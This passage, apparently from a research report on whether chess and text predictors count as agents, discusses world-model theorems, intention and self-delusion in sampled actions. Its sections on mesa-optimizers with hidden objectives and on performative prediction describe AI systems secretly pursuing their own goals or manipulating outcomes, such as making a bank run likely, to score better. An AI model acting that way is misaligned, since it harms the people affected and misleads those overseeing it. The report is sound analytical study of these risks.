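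The knight sacrifice shows why this is plausible. A network trained on finished games gets no feedback on what its own predictions lead to. It can learn that grandmasters sacrifice knights to get checkmate, but it can't learn to give up something itself for a later benefit, because none of its outputs has a later benefit.

Two systems with different histories can behave identically, which is a difficulty for Butlin's account. Suppose one network learns to solve Sokoban levels from rewards, and a second learns to predict the first one's moves until their outputs match on every level. If we let the second network control the game, it solves the same levels and recovers from the same mistakes. On Butlin's account, only the first has the goal of solving them. A defender can answer that history often settles what something is for. On this view, a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts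 kept animals alive by doing so, and an exact copy formed by accident would have no purpose. That may be right about purposes, but it does little to help us predict what the second network will do.

Leela's network is a hard case for this account. Each update to its policy is supervised learning on visit counts, but those counts come from games that earlier versions of the engine played to win. The outcomes of the earlier versions' moves therefore shaped what the network learned.

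The philosopher Leonard Dung doesn't set a single threshold for agency. He describes a system by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. A predictor could score well on planning and poorly on everything else. Dung's profile doesn't settle whether such a system should be called an "agent", but each dimension is scored separately, so finding look-ahead in a network raises its score for planning without changing its score for autonomy.

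### A predictor with an objective of its own

Training can produce a system that pursues something other than what the training rewarded. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, but as Astral Codex Ten points out, a monk can use his brain to choose celibacy.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) applies this concern to neural networks. It uses the term *mesa-optimizer* for a learned system that itself searches for options that score well on some objective. The paper describes two possible problems. Training may produce such a system unintentionally, and the system's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. The paper calls its own work "still only speculative".

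An inner optimizer with its own objective would differ from a predictor that plans on behalf of its characters. When the text moves from a thief to a policeman, the predictor switches to planning for the policeman's goal. The inner optimizer would keep its own objective, and it would predict both characters accurately only as long as doing so served that objective.

Training on log loss discourages many such objectives. If a network favoured moves that help White, its forecasts for weak players would be worse, and training would tend to remove the preference. But training can't remove an objective that never affects the forecasts on the training data, and it only weakly discourages one that rarely affects them. The example of the meaningless marker shows that a network with low loss can have a hidden objective, but it gives no reason to expect one, because something would also have to cause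 the network to develop it.

A network can have a lasting preference without having an objective. Leela's final layer favours safe moves, even in puzzles where this makes its predictions of the search worse. That bias stays the same from position to position, as an inner optimizer's objective would. But nobody has shown that the layer searches for ways to make the king safe, and a rule that raises the scores of cautious moves would have the same effect. To establish an inner optimizer, researchers would have to find both a search and an objective that stays fixed when the modelled agent changes. The chess experiments tested for look-ahead and, to a small extent, for search, but not for a fixed objective.

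### Steering one's own computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a strong enough predictor is already goal-directed, because it has to steer its own thinking. Suppose a system must predict the next line of a difficult proof. It can't follow every possible inference, so it has to decide which ideas to try and when to give up on them. If it makes these choices based on what it expects will help it find the answer, it is planning in service of its own task of prediction. Such a predictor would be like the detective, who works out a plan for the theft as part of her own plan to make an arrest.

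This argument applies best to systems that choose what to compute. The chess predictor that Jacob and colleagues built by adding search to Maia does this in a simple way, using a formula to pick which line to explore next. Language models that reason in writing do it to a greater degree, because each step they write affects what they can work out afterwards, and reinforcement learning rewards the steps that tend to end in correct answers.

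A network that predicts in one pass has much less computation to direct. Leela's network runs the same 15 layers on every position and can't spend longer on a hard one. Its attention heads carry different information in different positions, but no experiment has shown the network comparing several ways to compute a forecast and picking the most promising. Training may have settled in advance which information goes where, just as amortized planning settles which moves look good.

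A predictor can steer its computation towards an accurate answer without pursuing goals in the outside world. The detective can question a witness or set a trap if thinking isn't enough. A text predictor might likewise reduce its loss if it could obtain more computing time or get people to write more predictably. To do either on purpose, it would need to represent these as options and have some means of carrying them out. Training on finished text provides no such means and never rewards the attempt. The argument therefore makes it plausible that a very capable predictor has the narrow goal of predicting accurately, but separate evidence is needed to show that it would act on the world to achieve that goal.

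### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a *world model*, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The theorem does not show the converse, that any system with a world model is an agent.

The theorem has four conditions:

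- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities stay fixed, and some series of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent receives a goal as an input. The goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- On every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve.

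Someone who can give this agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.7, $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.9$) gives an equally precise estimate of the probability if it can handle goals about nine times as long.

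The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 70% of the time. Its goal is to try the door ten times and end up with either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$, and its first action commits it to one of the two. When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a probability of 0.65. When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a probability of 0.62. An optimal robot therefore switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ goes from 6 to 7, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time.

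Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the fourth condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of that kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize their actions and to environments they can only partly observe, and it requires competence on a much smaller set of goals. For agents that randomize, $\delta$ must be below one half, and the estimates are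 less accurate.

The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often cited for a similar conclusion. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that a certain kind of controller must behave deterministically. A controller that takes the same action in every state would satisfy the theorem, and such a controller needs no information about its environment.

None of these results implies that a system with a world model is an agent. A table that lists how often each action opens each door is a perfect world model, but it takes no actions. Behaviour depends on a goal as well as a model, and the same model is compatible with every goal. A robot built to open a door and one built to shut it can use the same table and take opposite actions. Richens and colleagues also caution that they proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

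The theorem implies that a perfect predictor of a general agent must encode a model of that agent's environment. Suppose a predictor receives the robot's goal and history and always correctly forecasts its next action. An observer could put the same series of bets to the predictor and recover the same probabilities from its forecasts. This supports a version of the claim that predicting agents requires something agents have, but the predictor needs knowledge of the environment rather than a goal.

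The robot example also shows a limit of the definition behind the theorem. Richens and colleagues define an agent by the action it outputs for each goal and history. The robot and its perfect predictor give identical outputs, so this definition doesn't distinguish them. The only difference is that the robot's output moves an arm, while the predictor's output is a forecast.

### Four systems compared

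The table applies the accounts to four examples from earlier sections: a program that infers a walker's goal by inverse planning, Leela's policy network alone, the same network inside Leela's search engine, and a language model that has learned only to predict text and plans a rhyme in its activations. Except for Kenton and colleagues' published general conclusions about trained networks, the entries are this report's own applications of the accounts.

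| What agency requires | Inverse planning program | Leela's network alone | Leela's network in its engine | Text model that plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning on a goal that isn't pretended | No, it plans for the walker | No, it forecasts a search | Yes, it plans for its own side | No, the goals are the characters' |
| Behaviour that a goal predicts well | Not the walker's goal | Usually, if the goal is winning | Yes, winning | A character's goal, but only in that character's scenes |
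| Adapting if its outputs had other effects | No | No | Yes, if its search uses the new rules | Not in general |
| The same, counting the process that made it | Yes, with its programmers | Yes, for predicting the search | Yes, for winning | Yes, for predicting text |
| Goals learned from outcomes | No | Disputable | Yes, through self-play | No |
| A high score on several dimensions | Only planning | Only some planning | Planning and goal-directedness, but little autonomy | Only some planning |

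The criterion in the fourth row classifies every system as an agent because it includes the people or training that shaped the system, and they would have shaped it differently if its behavior had produced different effects. The criterion therefore helps identify what a system was optimized for, but does little to distinguish planners from predictors.

In the other rows, the clearest change is between the second and third systems, although both contain the same network with the same weights. By itself, the network forecasts where a search will go. In the engine, that forecast guides a search for moves that help one side, and the engine plays the move it finds. The look-ahead inside the network is the same in both systems, but in the engine the network's output helps choose actions that affect whether the engine wins.

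Adding search to a predictor doesn't by itself make it an agent. Jacob and colleagues put a similar search around Maia to predict what people would play. Their system examines more lines than Leela's network does alone, but if it produces only accurate forecasts, it doesn't have White's victory as a goal.

An engineer could just as easily use the inverse planning program to control a robot. If the values it computes for goal A steer the wheels, the robot drives to A using the same numbers that the program uses to predict the walker's next step. If the engineer fixes A as the destination, the robot goes there even after the walker turns back. If the robot instead heads for whichever goal the program infers the walker has, it changes direction when she does. The robot acts in both cases, but its destination is independent of hers only in the first.

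## Whether a predictor acts when its samples are carried out

A robot driving to goal A and a program forecasting a walker's steps can use the same numbers, so whether a system acts may depend on what happens to its output. With a chess predictor, we can vary this while leaving the network alone. Suppose it has learned to predict human moves, and it receives the position with the knight sacrifice and a grandmaster's rating for White. People could use its output in three ways:

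1. A program records the network's move probabilities in a log.
2. A program draws one move at random from those probabilities and shows it on a screen.
3. A robot arm plays the sampled move on a real board, against a person with the black pieces.

The network does the same computation with or without a robot arm, but a knight moves and an opponent has to respond only if the arm carries out the move. What someone does can depend on things outside her head. For example, she turns on a light by flipping a switch only if the switch has power. But a person who flips a dead switch is still doing something on purpose, and it isn't clear that a network producing move probabilities is, with or without an arm.

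### Prediction and intention

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, compared predicting what one will do with expressing an intention to do it. If a student says "I am going to fail this exam" as a prediction and someone asks why, she gives evidence, such as how little she has studied. If she is expressing an intention to fail, she instead explains what makes failing attractive, perhaps that it will annoy her parents. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* notes that an answer like "because I always do what I want" looks like evidence, but only if she already intends to fail.

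The mating line in the chess puzzle makes the knight move attractive to White, and the predictor can also use it as evidence that a grandmaster will play the move. Attaching a robot arm to carry out the predicted moves doesn't change how the predictor uses the line, even if the arm's owner wants to win.

Anscombe also imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, while the detective changes his list. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*.

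The logged probabilities are like the detective's list. If White plays another move, the forecast was poor, and further training would adjust the network. When the robot arm carries out the sampled move, the sample is like a shopping list. If the arm puts the knight on the wrong square, its operator corrects the board, not the sample. The move on the screen could have either direction of fit, depending on whether the person reading it wants to know what White will do or what to play.

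By this test, the sampled move becomes an instruction when the arm carries it out, but that doesn't mean the network gives the instruction. If a passer-by found the detective's list and bought everything on it, she would be using it as a shopping list, but the detective would still only have made a record. Similarly, the operator who attaches the arm uses the network's prediction as an instruction.

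Donald Davidson argued in a 1963 essay that a person's main reason for an action is also its cause, as Linne summarizes in *Intention and Reasons for Action*. Such a reason combines a desire, or some similar attitude, with a belief that the action will serve it. A planning predictor may contain a representation of White's goal and a line that achieves it, and patching could show that both cause the output. But the goal belongs to whichever player the network is predicting, so it isn't the network's own reason to do anything. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly treat a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act as separate questions in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

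David Velleman's account of intention brings it closest to prediction. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he described someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why she is there, and stops. He thought people want to know what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect themselves to do. On his view, an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that the person holds partly because she wants it to come true.

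When the arm plays the network's samples, the network's forecasts are also self-fulfilling. If the network gives the knight move a 90% probability, the arm plays that move 90% of the time. The forecasts would match the frequencies of the moves even if the network favoured blunders. But a self-fulfilling forecast isn't necessarily an intention. An insomniac's expectation of lying awake may keep her awake, although she doesn't intend it. Similarly, the sampling program makes the network's forecasts come true, but the network didn't choose them because they would come true. A predictor that did would meet much more of Velleman's definition.

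### Whose move the robot plays

Suppose the input now describes a beginner, and the arm plays a sampled move that loses White's queen. The move may have been an excellent forecast, because beginners often play it. It was a mistake by the imaginary beginner, who was trying to win a pawn. The operator also made a mistake in letting this network choose if he wanted to win the game, but if he wanted a realistic training partner for a child, he got one.

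Shanahan and colleagues would attribute the attempt to win a pawn to the role and not to the network. They say the same about the threats that users have coaxed from chatbots, which they see as "role-play all the way down" rather than evidence of the model's real nature. Similarly, entering a grandmaster's rating replaces the beginner with a stronger character, and neither is the network's true self. The role explains what the move was for, but an imaginary beginner can't physically move a queen, so something outside the role has to account for what happened on the board.

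Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers another candidate. He argues that the language models people talk to are *quasi-agents* with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as though they had beliefs and desires, whether or not they really do. He thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account concentrates on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like from the inside.

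If we treat the record of a chess game as the thread, each game has its own player, even when the same weights produce the moves in all of them. The player in a real game responds to an actual opponent's moves, so we can interpret more of its behaviour than that of a character in a finished story. However, if the arm plays the network's samples for both sides, one record contains two players with opposite goals, and we have to specify the side as well as the thread to identify a single agent.

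With an ordinary move predictor, the action is most plausibly the operator's, just as a person who lets a die choose her move still makes the move. If the arm runs unattended, there may be no one who intends the particular move, although someone intended the arm to play whatever came up. The whole apparatus moves the piece as a dishwasher washes plates. The case for calling it an agent is stronger if its outputs depend on what they will bring about, as they do when Leela's search guides its moves.

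### A model's own samples as evidence

Sampling also changes what a model can properly infer from the record of past events. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

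Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty. If a sample from the model decides which box to open instead, the choice carries no information about where the prize is. When the sample is box 1 and the model treats that choice as the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, but it is wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

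The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an *intervention*, written $do(a)$, which is no evidence about anything that happened before it:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1, \qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, because that is an effect of the choice.

Self-delusion can also prevent a system from learning through trial and error. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, one of five levers paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the best, and its sample happens to be lever 3. If it treats the sample as the expert's choice, the probability that lever 3 is the best rises to 60%. If the lever then fails to pay, the probability becomes

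$$\frac{0.6\times 0.25}{0.6\times 0.25+0.4\times 0.75}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

The model pulled a lever at random and won nothing, yet it now rates that lever more highly. Treating the pull as an intervention would lower the probability to 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each method. Two of the runs without interventions settled mostly on a wrong lever, while all three with interventions ended up mostly pulling the best one.

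A language model can make the same mistake because its input mixes its own earlier words with other people's. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then continues as if Maxwell were the author. The same can happen in chess when a network is given the whole board but not the players' ratings. If it samples a blunder for White, it treats the blunder as evidence that White is weak and becomes more likely to sample another.

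Treating samples as evidence is correct when the model is inventing the whole episode. If it also samples what is in the box, the result is a consistent story about an expert who finds a prize. The inference becomes a mistake when the contents of a real box replace the model's continuation. The same network's inference can therefore be correct when it writes a story about a chess game and incorrect when a robot plays its moves against someone.

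Ortega and colleagues propose training the model on its own choices. The model samples an action, an expert then shows what she would have done in that situation, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to her action. Existing records aren't enough for this training, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem is small when the rest of the input already reveals what the expert knew.

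Douglas and colleagues tested another remedy, which needs no expert. They trained a small transformer on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the code, but part of it changed each time and the records didn't reveal it. The network learned to predict success even after its own guesses. When they trained it further on its own attempts, with failures marked, their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network had learned that its own actions were guesses, but it still didn't have the code, so its success rate hardly changed (16.3% to 17.1%).

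### Playing as if someone less able will take over

A model can also be wrong about its own future moves. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does afterwards. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns to predict players who choose at random. To get good play from it, we tell it that the player wins and sample its moves. A random player who starts with a diamond has only a one in four chance of choosing two more. The probability that a winner started with a diamond is therefore

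$$P(\text{diamond first}\mid\text{win})=\frac{\frac12\times\frac14}{\frac12\times\frac14+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac13.$$

The model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. When it starts with a diamond, it always wins, because it then plays the only winning continuation, two more diamonds. It chooses this opening less often because the players it learned from would often have failed to follow it with two more diamonds. It wins $\frac13\times 1+\frac23\times\frac12=\frac23$ of its games, but could win them all by always starting with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

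The model's prediction is perfect, so a larger model trained on more of the same games would make the same choice. Something similar could happen with the knight sacrifice. If weak players usually miss the mate after sacrificing the knight, the sacrifice is rare in the games they win. A network told that a weak player wins as White may avoid the sacrifice, even though it would find the rook move afterwards.

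Training the model on its own winning games corrects this. Half of those games start with a diamond, so after one round of retraining the model starts with a diamond half the time. This rises to two thirds after a second round and four fifths after a third. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this procedure leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of a general type, provided the original model gives every action nonzero probability.

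They also trained a network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it predict moves in games it would win. Against an opponent who moved at random, with draws counting as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it moved first. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. Measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only guarantees that incoherence disappears in the limit, but it makes the higher score weak evidence that the network became more coherent.

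Retraining a predictor only on the games it won brings it closer to agency than having a robot arm play its moves does. The arm lets the sampled moves affect an opponent, but the network's probabilities stay the same. Retraining makes its later probabilities depend on the results of its earlier moves.

Without that selection, training a network on its own samples doesn't move it in any consistent direction. Training on each sample raises that sample's probability and lowers those of the alternatives, and these changes cancel out on average. The probabilities can still drift by chance when there are few samples.

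### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A sampled move displayed on a screen can affect the game without a robot arm, for example if White sees it before moving. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought such effects ruled out reliable economic forecasting, because people would act on any authoritative forecast. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), three later scholars replied that a forecast can still equal the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning and called such predictions *performative*.

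There may be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose a bank has a 0.1 probability of failing if the published forecast is below 0.5, and 0.6 otherwise, because a high forecast makes customers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6 would both be right. Their expected log losses are

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.47 \text{ bits}, \qquad -0.6\log_2 0.6-0.4\log_2 0.4\approx 0.97 \text{ bits}.$$

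A predictor rewarded for accuracy in this loop gets a higher reward for bringing about the safer bank, but only because that outcome is more certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank for which forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the probability of a run would all be accurate. The log losses at 0.1 and 0.9 are equal, so a predictor could do just as well by making a run very likely. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out more generally that optimizing a rule for accuracy does not account for whether the outcomes are good.

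Rewarding accuracy can favour a false forecast. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.15 plus half the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 0.3, with an expected loss of 0.88 bits. A forecast of 0.1 lowers the true probability to 0.2. Although this forecast is half the true probability, its expected loss is 0.79 bits, because the outcome is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions and setting aside forecasts that rule out an outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate. In the earlier example, the best forecast is accurate only because small changes to it do not affect the bank.

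For events with two outcomes, a scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small, though extreme rules may be impractical. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do so in every case. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found that adding audits to a model of expert forecasting made it possible to remove the incentive to manipulate. Accuracy may be easier to achieve than Morgenstern feared. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasts can always be accurate by one modern standard, however they influence events, but that accurate forecasts are often undesirable.

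### Why fixed text gives no such reward

Suppose the forecast is $p$ and the event then has probability $f(p)$. A predictor rewarded in the loop can lower

$$-f(p)\log_2 p-(1-f(p))\log_2(1-p)$$

both by matching $p$ to $f(p)$ and by moving $f(p)$ to a value that is easier to predict. When a network trains on fixed text, a constant $q$, the frequency of the event in the data, replaces $f(p)$, and the best forecast is simply $p=q$. No forecast can change $q$, so training never favours one for its influence.

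A developer can retrain a predictor repeatedly on data that its forecasts have affected without creating that reward, as long as each round treats the latest data as fixed. In the first bank example, suppose the initial forecast is 0.7. The event then happens 60% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.6, and the forecast stays there even though 0.1 would have had half the loss. If the initial forecast is 0.3, the next is 0.1, and the forecast stays there too. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the starting conditions determine which accurate forecast such a procedure reaches, and nothing in the procedure selects the one with the lowest loss.

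Reinforcement learning could make that selection. If a developer lets the predictor publish different forecasts, measures the loss after each one and strengthens those with the lowest loss, the predictor will learn to forecast 0.1. The incentive would be extreme with the robot arm. A network rewarded for accurately forecasting the arm's moves could reach zero loss by giving a single move a probability of 100%, even if that move lost the queen. It would be making its forecast come true because accuracy is rewarded, which is close to Velleman's account of intention, though it still wouldn't be trying to win at chess.

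### Outputs that return as training data

Text predictors already influence some of the text that later models learn from. According to *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023), this happens when people publish a model's output on web pages, carry out plans it has written or pick up ideas from it, and when other software uses its output as input. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call every token a model generates for a user a "micro-action".

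They based this on *active inference*, a theory in which an organism reduces its prediction errors both by revising its expectations and by acting to make them come true. In their view, language models fit the theory except that they mostly don't perceive the effects of what they do. At the time, a new generation of a model appeared only about once a year. They expected three developments to close this gap, in order of how tight the resulting loop would be:

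- Later models train on earlier models' outputs that people have published.
- Developers use conversations with a model to train its next version.
- A model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

Kulveit and colleagues predicted that closing the loop would make models more like agents, and could lead them to change the world to match their predictions without anyone designing them to. Whether that follows depends on how training uses the data. Suppose a chatbot explains a theorem in an unusual way, people repeat the explanation in blog posts, and the next model learns to predict those posts. The first model has made the world more like its own output. But training rewards the next model only for predicting text that already exists, as it would if a human teacher had invented the explanation.

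Such a loop can preserve mistakes as well as good explanations. Ortega and colleagues warned that if a model's text enters a web corpus, learning from that corpus will only confirm the model's delusions. If thousands of pages repeat a chatbot's wrong guess that Maxwell wrote a paper, a later model trained on those pages is likely to predict his name, even if neither model has a goal of spreading the error.

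Comparing whole models could still reward influence. Suppose developers release two versions, wait a year, and keep the one that better predicts new writing on the web. If people have adopted more of one version's phrases, that version has an advantage. Over many generations of models, this could favour those that make human writing more predictable, even if every training update treats its training text as fixed.
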